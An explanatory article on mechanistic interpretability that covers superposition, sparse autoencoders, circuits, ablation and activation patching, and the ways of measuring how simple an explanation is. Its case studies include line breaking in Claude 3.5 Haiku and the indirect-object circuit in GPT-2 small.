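# Simple and complex explanations of what happens inside neural networks

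## What an explanation of a neural network consists of

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure sets the numbers in those steps, so nobody chooses them by hand. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network gets from the input to the output. An *explanation* is a description of a network's internal parts and steps from which a reader can derive some of what the network does. It can be one sentence or many pages long, and the writer has to decide how much to leave out. Most interpretability research is on language models, which continue a piece of text by predicting what comes next.

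### The parts of a network

A network's *parameters* are the numbers adjusted during training. They determine how strongly each part of the network affects the others, and after training they stay the same whatever the input. Large language models have billions or trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Developers start with random values. The model then predicts the next word of some text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. These two steps repeat trillions of times.

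*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input, and they change with the input. The simplest component that produces them is a neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, which a series of *layers* processes in sequence. GPT-3, a 2020 model, has 96 layers. Within a layer, neurons process each token separately, while *attention heads* move information between tokens. In a sentence about Marie Curie, a head might copy information from the name to a later "she".

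The *residual stream* is the running list of numbers for each token, to which every layer adds its results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It is crowded because a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the list has entries. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has entries.

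### Neurons, features and superposition

Describing what each neuron responds to sometimes works as an explanation of an image model, where some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. It mostly fails for language models, because a reader learns very little from knowing that a typical neuron is active. Such a neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

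Researchers therefore look for a different unit, the *feature*, which is a direction or pattern in a network's activity that stands for something in the input or the output. A pattern is a particular mix of activations, with some neurons high, some low and most near zero. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered Austin. Before it answered, features for Texas became active, although the text doesn't mention Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and switched on features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

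The leading explanation for why a network spreads its features across neurons is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, at the risk of confusing some of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest possible case. A network must store two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1, in a single number, x. It stores x = a − b, and a later step takes a positive x to mean that a is present and a negative x to mean that b is present. This is correct unless both are present, in which case x is zero and both appear absent. If each feature independently appears in one input out of a hundred, the shared code fails once in ten thousand inputs, whereas a network that stored a perfectly and dropped b would be wrong about b once in a hundred. By this measure of error, sharing is better whenever each feature is present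 less than half the time.

Small networks can learn to store more features than they have numbers to store them in. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two numbers. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

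Superposition can happen, but whether it accounts for the polysemantic neurons of large language models is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis for those models, and cites evidence that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors considered defining features as the concepts in the input that humans can understand, but hesitated because a network that predicts the shapes of proteins might rely on some chemical structure that nobody understands yet. They settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, a definition they call slightly circular.

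The parts of a network that an explanation should name may not be the parts shown in a diagram of its architecture. Researchers have to find them first, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list.

### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a tiny invented example, in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Nothing else in the network matters for this completion. The paper adds that real circuits are much messier.

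Researchers can test whether a part matters by removing or replacing its activity and seeing what changes. This is called *ablation*, and the replacement is commonly zero or the part's average activation. In a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and others, which Shi and colleagues review, ablating single neurons that respond to French text raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can evidently detect French well even when the model's predictions hardly depend on it.

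*Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, saves some of the activations, and pastes them into a run on a second prompt. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". If pasting one layer's activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer towards Paris, that layer carries information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can show. Using activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the network represents the language of the text, but not where it represents the landmark.

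The direction of pasting also matters, as the invented Nobel circuit shows. Suppose the second prompt consists of random words. If the researcher pastes activations from the random-word run into the good run, one part at a time, "Prize" disappears whether the part is the head, the neuron or either input word, so the test reveals every part of the circuit. If the researcher instead pastes good activations into the random-word run, only the neuron restores "Prize", because neither the head's output nor the word "Peace" is enough alone. A researcher who ran only the second test would report a circuit with one part, and that explanation would be simple only because of the choice of test.

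### The aim of mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding parts like these and working out what they do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about the role of each part, and testing the hypotheses. They consider a network understood when people can use what they know about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something else useful with it. Behavioural studies, by contrast, only record the network's outputs on a finite set of inputs. Related methods identify which words of the input affected the output most, but not what the network did with them. Barez and colleagues give the main reason for looking inside, which is that two networks can produce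 identical outputs by quite different computations, one of which relies on a shortcut that fails in new situations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore argue that an explanation should not only give the right outputs but also have intermediate steps that match the network's activations, layer by layer.

### One behaviour described twice

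Source code, old emails and scanned court rulings often have lines of a fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to put the line breaks in the right places. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. The short version of their answer fits in a sentence:

> The model counts the characters in the current line, compares the count with the width of the earlier lines, and breaks the line if the next word will not fit.

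The long version starts with the model's input, a sequence of integers, one per token, that doesn't record how many characters each token has. The model has to learn this in training, and the numbers it first looks up for a token do reflect the token's length. Attention heads in the first layer then estimate how many characters have passed since the last line break. When the break is only a few tokens back, a head puts its weight on the break. Further along, it spreads its weight over the most recent tokens. The heads roughly multiply the number of tokens since the break by four, the approximate average number of characters per token, and correct the result if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Different heads cover different distances. The sum of five of them predicts the true count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach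 0.97.

The model then stores the count in the residual stream as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. With up to 150 positions to tell apart, a single number that grew with the count would need either a very large range or steps too small to read reliably. The same curve can also be described as ten features, each active over its own stretch of the line (one from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65), and the stretches get wider further along.

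The width of the earlier lines lies on a similar curve, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. A second group of attention heads compares the character count with this width. Each head in effect rotates one curve against the other so that every count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then responds strongly when the line is nearly full. One head alone would give much the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17, but the model has several heads with different offsets, and their sum covers the whole range. The number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate the words that fit from the words that do not. On real text, a boundary of this kind ranks a true line break above a non-break about 91% of the time.

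To test the explanation, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's six-dimensional representation of the count with the average activations for a different count, and the model's prediction about the line break changed. Even the long version of the explanation has gaps, and they list several. For example, they do not know how the model determines the line width when there are several earlier lines to infer it from.

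The one-sentence version loses very little for ordinary prose. When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped text to widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line, as expected from that version. They then inserted the string "@@" into an ordinary passage without changing the length of the line. In listings of changes to computer code, this string marks a place where the count might have to restart. Under the one-sentence version, the insertion should have no effect, but it disrupted the predicted line break because attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break now attended partly to the "@@". The researchers also tested 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the model's top prediction, but a few, mostly strings that occur in code, disrupted it substantially.

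Whether the lost detail matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The one-sentence version is enough for someone checking whether the model will wrap a letter properly. Someone who has to say what could make the model fail also needs to know that the count depends on particular attention heads, and that other things in the text can make those heads attend elsewhere. The long version doesn't mention "@@" either, but it identifies the heads, and the researchers found the weak point by looking at what else those heads do in other kinds of text.

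Extra detail can also make a true explanation needlessly complicated. The researchers first explained line breaking as a network of separate features and the links between them. They later found the curves, which made the explanation simpler, and after finding one of the comparing heads they could predict that there had to be others. They call the needless complexity of the earlier explanation a "complexity tax".

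Line breaking is also about as easy a case as researchers are likely to get, because the quantity in question is known in advance and easy to measure. Most behaviours have no such quantity. Using 30 million features on the same model, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In the Dallas example, the model goes through Texas but also uses a shortcut that a two-step explanation omits.

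Researchers can read every parameter and activation of a neural network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, which biologists cannot do with a cell. But a person can follow only a few steps at a time, and Barez and colleagues consider it impractical for people to inspect features and circuits by hand at current model sizes. Any explanation of a trillion-parameter model that a person can read and use will leave out nearly all of the model, so someone has to choose what to include.

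## What "simple" can mean

People use "simple" for at least five properties of an explanation, so two researchers who both prefer the simpler explanation may choose different ones. An explanation may posit few things, take few bits to write down, be the output of a short computer program, use few of its parts on any one input, or be easy for a person to work through by hand. It can have one of these properties without the others, so a claim that one explanation is simpler than another means little unless the speaker names the measure.

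### Definitions in the Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turned the qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good theory into a checklist for explanations of neural networks, the Explanatory Virtues Framework. They hold that these qualities make an explanation more likely to be true, though other philosophers dispute this for simplicity. They rank simplicity among the most important, along with success on new data and being hard to vary (no small edit improves the explanation's fit by more than it adds in complexity). To show why simplicity matters, they consider a complete record of every calculation a network performs on one input. The record is accurate and testable, but it is as long as the calculation itself, and a reader learns nothing from it about the next input.

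They define simplicity in three ways, and a lower number is better for each. *Parsimony* is the number of entities the explanation posits. *Conciseness* is its description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down for a reader who already knows some background theory. *K-complexity*, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

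Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the count of entities slippery. It is often unclear what counts as one entity, and an intricate entity adds as much to the total as a plain one. In the line-breaking example, describing the character count as one curve instead of ten features makes the explanation ten times simpler by this measure, although the curve is more intricate than any single feature.

Description length and Kolmogorov complexity can also differ greatly. Writing out the first million decimal digits of π takes about 3.3 million bits, but a program that calculates them fits in a few thousand. Kolmogorov complexity has two drawbacks as a measure of explanations. First, no program can calculate it for every string, so in practice researchers can only find upper limits. Second, the shortest program may explain nothing. If someone trains a small network to add numbers, using examples generated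 by a few lines of code, the training script and its random seed reproduce every parameter exactly. Together they may be a thousand times shorter than the list of parameters, but they don't explain how the trained network adds.

The other two senses come from machine learning. Sparsity means that few parts are in use on a given input. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers measure it by counting the features with nonzero strength, a number written L0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as a way of counting entities, but it ignores inactive features, however many there are. Simulatability, as Lipton (2016) uses the term in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, means that a person could take a model's input and parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.

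### Two accounts of the same activations

Suppose two sparse autoencoders reproduce the same layer's activations equally well. On a typical token, one uses 30 features from a dictionary (its full list of features) of 1,000, and the other uses 15 from a dictionary of 1,000,000. The second is twice as sparse, but its dictionary is a thousand times larger.

To compare their description lengths, suppose someone sends each account to a colleague who already has the dictionary. There are about 2¹⁹¹ ways to choose 30 features out of 1,000, so naming the right set takes about 191 bits. Naming 15 out of 1,000,000 takes about 259 bits, because the sender has to pick each feature from a much larger dictionary. The colleague also needs to know how strongly each feature is active. At 8 bits per strength, enough for 256 levels, the totals become about 431 and 379 bits, so the sparser account is longer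 when only the set of features is sent but shorter when the strengths are included.

The sender could instead list the features by number. A number takes about 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one, so the names alone take about 300 bits in both accounts, for 30 features from the small dictionary or 15 from the large one. This code is less efficient because it also encodes the order of the list, which the colleague doesn't need.

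| What the sender transmits | 30 features out of 1,000 | 15 features out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Names as an unordered set | 191 bits | 259 bits |
| Names as a list | 299 bits | 299 bits |
| Unordered set and strengths | 431 bits | 379 bits |
| List and strengths | 539 bits | 419 bits |
| The dictionary itself, once | 6.1 million bits | 6.1 billion bits |

The last row matters if the colleague doesn't have the dictionary yet. Each feature in the dictionary is a list of numbers as long as the activation vector, which has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. At 8 bits per number, one feature takes 6,144 bits. The sender transmits the dictionary only once, so it adds fewer bits per token as the text gets longer. The larger dictionary takes about 6.1 billion more bits to send than the 1,000-feature one but saves about 52 bits per token, so it gives the shorter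 total only if the text is longer than about 118 million tokens.

### The choice of code

Any code makes some things short to describe and others long. The most efficient code uses about −log₂ P bits for something with probability P, so choosing a code means deciding in advance which things are likely. This is why the definition of conciseness includes a background theory. "The model counts the characters" is a short explanation because English has a word for counting and the reader already knows how to do it.

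Kolmogorov complexity might seem to avoid the problem, since it allows any program at all, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem*, a result from the 1960s, limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program in language A that prints x. To prove it, write an interpreter for B in language A, that is, a program that runs B programs. Any B program then works in A if the interpreter comes before it, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant depends on the two languages and not on x.

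Under the invariance theorem, changing the description language changes the length of a string's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits. That number hardly matters when the total runs to billions of bits, but it can matter for explanations short enough for people to read. A hundred words of English take roughly 5,000 bits at 8 bits per character, while the fixed number can be as large as an interpreter for an everyday programming language, which usually takes far more. Which of two such explanations is shorter may therefore depend on the language, without contradicting the theorem. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol prints their favourite explanation. The practical remedy is to choose one code before comparing explanations, and to count the vocabulary as part of the length.

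### Description length instead of sparsity

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes judging sparse autoencoders by description length. Researchers usually train for sparsity as a stand-in for human understanding, which they cannot put into a training objective directly. But they can always lower L0, the number of active features, by making the dictionary bigger. At the extreme, every possible text has its own feature, L0 is 1, and the dictionary is just a lookup table.

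Ayonrinde and colleagues put the length of an account at no more than about L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits, where B is the number of bits per strength and D is the size of the dictionary. This is the list code from the table. They applied it to an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token, and got 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations. They report 13,993 bits for the lookup table over all texts of 128 tokens, but they seem to have multiplied by B where their formula adds it. The formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure, but the comparison slightly favors it because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two lose nothing.

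They also trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. With many active features and a small dictionary, the features were dots and fragments. With few active features and a very large dictionary, they looked like whole digits from the training data. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description was between these two, and its features were pen strokes that several digits could share.

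Description length can also be used to decide when to split features. Suppose one feature stands for French text and another for text about food, and each is active on a tenth of inputs. An autoencoder could replace them with three features: French but not food, food but not French, and French text about food. Splitting always lowers L0, because one feature is active instead of two when both topics occur. By the formulas that Ayonrinde and colleagues use, the original two features take 0.94 bits per input. If the topics are unrelated, the three features take 0.95 bits, so splitting isn't worthwhile. If nine in ten French texts are about food, the three features take only 0.60 bits, and the combined feature is useful.

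An explanation can be short but unreadable, like a compressed computer file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require *independent additivity*, which means that a reader should be able to understand each feature separately, and that the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. The dots, strokes and whole digits all meet this requirement, so the choice among them still depends on description length.

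### Explanations of whole networks

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies description length to explanations of a network's structure as well as its activations. The total is the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to recover what the network does from it. The length of the corrections measures how faithful the explanation is. Statisticians usually minimize the sum of two such lengths because their data are noisy. Researchers know a network's parameters exactly, so the paper instead proposes setting a limit on the error and finding the shortest explanation within it. The limit applies to each part that the explanation covers, because otherwise someone could label every part "a mathematical function", which is true but uninformative.

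They then divide the length of the explanation itself into two costs. The *representation cost* is the number of bits needed to write down the parts and the connections between them. The *interpretation cost* is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader already has. Rewriting a network in terms of simpler parts shortens the total only if it reduces the representation cost by at least as much as it increases the interpretation cost. This rule, which they call the parsimony criterion, is the framework's main addition to the 2024 proposal, where description length had no separate term for interpretation cost.

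Their worked example is a small invented classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They use 8 bits per parameter and 16 bits for each part or connection in the diagram:

- As a single block with 256 parameters, the classifier takes 2,096 bits.
- With separate animal and colour parts that share some inputs, it takes 1,824.
- After they remove an unnecessary connection from the shared inputs to the colour part, it takes 1,744.

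They say that the exact constants matter less than the direction of the change, and the last step would save bits under any such code because it removes both parameters and wiring. The comparison with the single block depends more on the constants. At 80 bits per part or connection, the single block takes 2,288 bits and the final version 2,320, so the single block would count as simpler. The choice of code matters for small examples like this one, as it does for sparse autoencoders.

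The interpretation cost is harder to pin down because it varies from reader to reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of parts they expect people to find easy, such as sparse ones. A shorter explanation is then easier to interpret, but only to the extent that this expectation is correct. They concede that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing capacity, which no person has.

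A description length can be precisely defined and still measure the wrong thing. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the parameters of a small language model into simple pieces, only a few of which matter on any one input. This gives a short description of the parameters the model uses. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the nonlinear steps that turn inputs into outputs, and a short description of the parameters does not guarantee that. A piece that takes few numbers to write down may still affect thousands of neurons, and whether each neuron switches on also depends on its other inputs. They therefore treat the length of the parameter description as a stand-in. They know of no principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and call finding one an open problem.

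### Ease for a human reader

Unlike the measures in bits, simulatability involves a person trying to follow the explanation. Its definition depends on what counts as a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that this is subjective but thinks the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude, because human cognition is so limited. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets the limit for a person of normal cognition at a linear regression with two variables, or a decision tree with two levels and four end points, a limit that would rule out almost every model in use today.

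Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to use it once. A decision tree with 20 levels can have more than a million end points, too many for a person to take in as a whole, but getting from an input to an answer takes only 20 comparisons. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. A long enough list of rules, for example, can be harder to follow than a compact network.

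Some researchers use "simulatability" differently. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines it as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, which they can do without working through any calculation. For example, the one-sentence account of line breaking lets a reader predict where most breaks will fall, although nobody could step through the attention heads by hand.

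A third approach is to calculate a complexity score. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt et al., 2020) does this for explanations that give each part of the input a weight for its influence on the answer. It turns the weights into shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and defines complexity as their entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. For a five-word sentence, the score ranges from 0, when one word has all the weight, to about 1.61, when all five have equal weight. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

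In *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues tested whether this score matches what people want. They showed three annotators pairs of explanations for how small language models had classified the sentiment of a text. The annotators chose which explanation put weight on fewer words, which emphasized the words they would have attended to themselves, and which was easier to make sense of. They largely agreed about which was simpler, with pairwise agreement between 0.84 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the other two questions, agreement was only between 0.21 and 0.35. The explanation they judged simpler was only slightly more likely to be the one they found easier to make sense of (correlation 0.27).

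This result comes from only three annotators, and weights on words are a much cruder kind of explanation than a circuit. Still, it suggests that a simplicity score shouldn't be treated as a measure of understanding, because people can agree that an explanation is simple and disagree about whether it makes sense. In another experiment, texts that people found hard to label did not generally get more complex explanations. On all four datasets in a further test, the best-performing classifier had more complex explanations than the worst, so a researcher who selected for simple explanations might end up with a worse model.

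## When an explanation leaves out too much

An explanation may be short because the network does something simple or because the writer left out something important. A reader can't distinguish these cases by measuring how simple the explanation is, and also needs to know its *scope*, the set of inputs and questions its author means it to cover. An explanation is *too thin* if it omits something that changes the answer to a question within its scope. A reader can check this by answering the question from the explanation alone, then adding the omitted fact and answering again. The explanation was too thin if the answer changes or if the reader couldn't answer the first time.

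The line-breaking example helps to distinguish thinness from other properties of explanations. An explanation in which the model counts words instead of characters would be false, however detailed it was. An explanation checked only on 80-character lines would be *local*, which does no harm until someone applies it to other widths. The one-sentence explanation is *abstract*, because it leaves out the attention heads but contains nothing false. The "@@" experiment showed that it is too thin for working out what could disrupt the breaks. An *idealized* explanation includes a simplification its author knows is false, such as the assumption that every token has exactly four characters. That assumption gives about the right count for average text but the wrong count for a line of long words.

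An abstract or idealized explanation leaves out too much only if the simplification changes an answer within the explanation's scope. If the explanation fails a test, its author can reply that it was never meant for that input, unless they stated the scope before the test.

### Three accounts of harmless omission

Philosophers of science disagree about which omissions are harmless. Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), argues that an explanation should keep only what makes a difference to the outcome. The explainer starts with true statements about the causes that together entail the outcome, then deletes statements or makes them less specific for as long as what remains still entails it. If a red ball weighing 412 grams breaks a window, the explainer can omit the colour and replace "412 grams" with "heavy enough".

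On this view, extra detail can make an explanation worse. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, repeat the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Strevens can also explain idealization. Textbooks derive Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, as if the molecules never collided with one another. Strevens interprets this false assumption as conveying that the collisions make no difference to the law.

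How much an explanation can leave out depends on how finely the explainer describes the outcome. The ball's exact weight may not matter to whether the window breaks, but it does matter to which pieces it breaks into. An explanation can also be made too general. "Either a heavy ball hit the window or a loud noise shattered it" still entails that the window broke. Strevens rules this out by requiring that an explanation describe a single kind of causal process, but it is hard to say exactly when two processes are of the same kind.

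Carl Craver and David Kaplan, in *Are More Details Better?* (2020), propose that a complete explanation of a mechanism contains all and only the relevant details. Some critics had supposed that they wanted every fact, down to the atoms. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. The parts of a language model that explain why it answered "Mary" instead of "John" may differ from the parts that explain why it answered with a name instead of "the". For a given contrast, adding a relevant detail always improves the explanation. But in a densely connected network, nearly every part has some small effect on nearly every contrast, so the complete explanation may be almost as large as the network. Craver and Kaplan don't expect anyone to write it down, but their standard doesn't specify how incomplete an explanation can be and still be good enough.

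Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), disagrees with Strevens about false assumptions. She argues that scientists often make them about factors that do make a difference, and rarely try to remove them later. Scientists usually want to understand one causal pattern among many, and a false assumption can set the other influences aside. For example, someone studying gravity can ignore the air resistance that a parachute designer has to include. Potochnik requires that the pattern really be present in the phenomenon, so a false assumption is not justified just because it is convenient. Researchers can check this in a neural network by comparing the simplified account with the network itself, because they can change any part and run it again. This comparison is often impractical in other sciences.

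### The indirect object identification circuit

The most studied comparison of this kind concerns a small grammatical task, in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that does this in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A model can solve the task in three steps: find all the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

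They traced the computation backwards from the output. First they replaced the signal from one head at a time with its signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for the heads whose replacement changed the answer most. Then they looked for the heads that those heads depended on, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of heads | Where they look | What they contribute |
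|---|---|---|
| Previous token | From "went" back to the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
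| Name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | From the last word to the names | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover | From the last word, mostly to the names | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues calculated that the circuit makes up 1.1% of the model, counting each attention head at each token position separately. Counted by heads alone, it is 26 of 144, or 18%. Neither figure includes the layers of neurons, which the researchers left running. When they removed every neuron layer except the first, the model could no longer do the task. The explanation therefore covers only the attention heads, and assumes that the neurons work normally.

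### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A language model gives each possible next token a score, or *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the correct name's logit minus the other name's. For the whole model, M, this difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". To measure the circuit, C, they ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's activity with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. They set three criteria using F, the average logit difference.

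*Faithfulness* means that the circuit performs like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's performance of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

*Completeness* means that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them to answer correctly. Either one alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only one omits half of the mechanism. Researchers can detect the omission by removing the same parts from the circuit C and the model M and comparing what is left. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. There are too many sets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tested some of them. The gaps were small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads, but when they searched for the worst case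 they found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference.

*Minimality* means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that, once K is removed, also removing v noticeably changes the circuit's performance. Every head passed this test, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

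Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find a way to confuse the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. They added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They do not fully understand these errors, because the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which never happens in the sentences they analysed.

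The scope also has to include the choice of model. Earlier studies found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this task, while models in the Pythia family share a different one. Sun and Toneva (2026) used these findings as a test case in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Their measure of whether two models work in the same way, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

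### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, which write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over. Four of these behave much like name movers even in the intact model, while the others vary, with some copying both names, for example. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

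Backup heads make ablation harder to interpret. Someone who removed the name movers and saw a drop of 5% might conclude that they hardly matter, although the intact model relies mainly on them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Rushing and Nanda, who found that the parts after an ablated head partly compensate for its loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. This effect is called *self-repair*. The measured effect of an ablation therefore combines what the part was doing with how the rest of the network reacts. Even a large effect doesn't identify the part's job, because several different jobs could produce it.

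Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit for comparison, which left out both the backup and the negative name movers. Its gap in faithfulness was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Since it omitted some heads that raise the score and some that lower it, the errors may have partly cancelled. But when the researchers removed whole classes of heads, the model did much better than the small circuit, because the model had replacements. The small circuit may be enough to explain why GPT-2 small answers "Mary", and Strevens's procedure would probably favour it. But it leaves out too much to explain what happens if someone disables the name movers, and its faithfulness score doesn't reveal this.

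### What takes the place of the omitted parts

The figure of 87% also depends on how the researchers ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied the procedure:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
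| Paste in activity from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate outside heads and circuit heads alike, except at the token positions the circuit specifies, versus ignoring positions | Lower when positions are ignored |
| Use more sentences to compute the average | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

The third row compares letting a head in the circuit work only at the words where the circuit uses it with letting it work at every word. Cutting individual connections at the specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. That procedure gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the whole model did.

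A circuit's score can depend on whether we average the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose that the model's logit difference is 1 on one sentence and 7 on another, and that the circuit's is 2 and 4. The averages are 4 for the model and 3 for the circuit, so the circuit scores 75%. But the percentages for the separate sentences are 200% and 57%, which average 129%. Real scores varied a lot between sentences. Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

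The choice of replacement determines what the circuit explains. Setting a head's activity to zero deletes everything the head contributes, while replacing it with an average deletes only what varies between the sentences used for the average. All of the three-name sentences call for a name at the end, so the average preserves the information that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if the researcher only wants to know how the model picks the right one. Craver and Kaplan would tell the researcher to distinguish these two contrasts.

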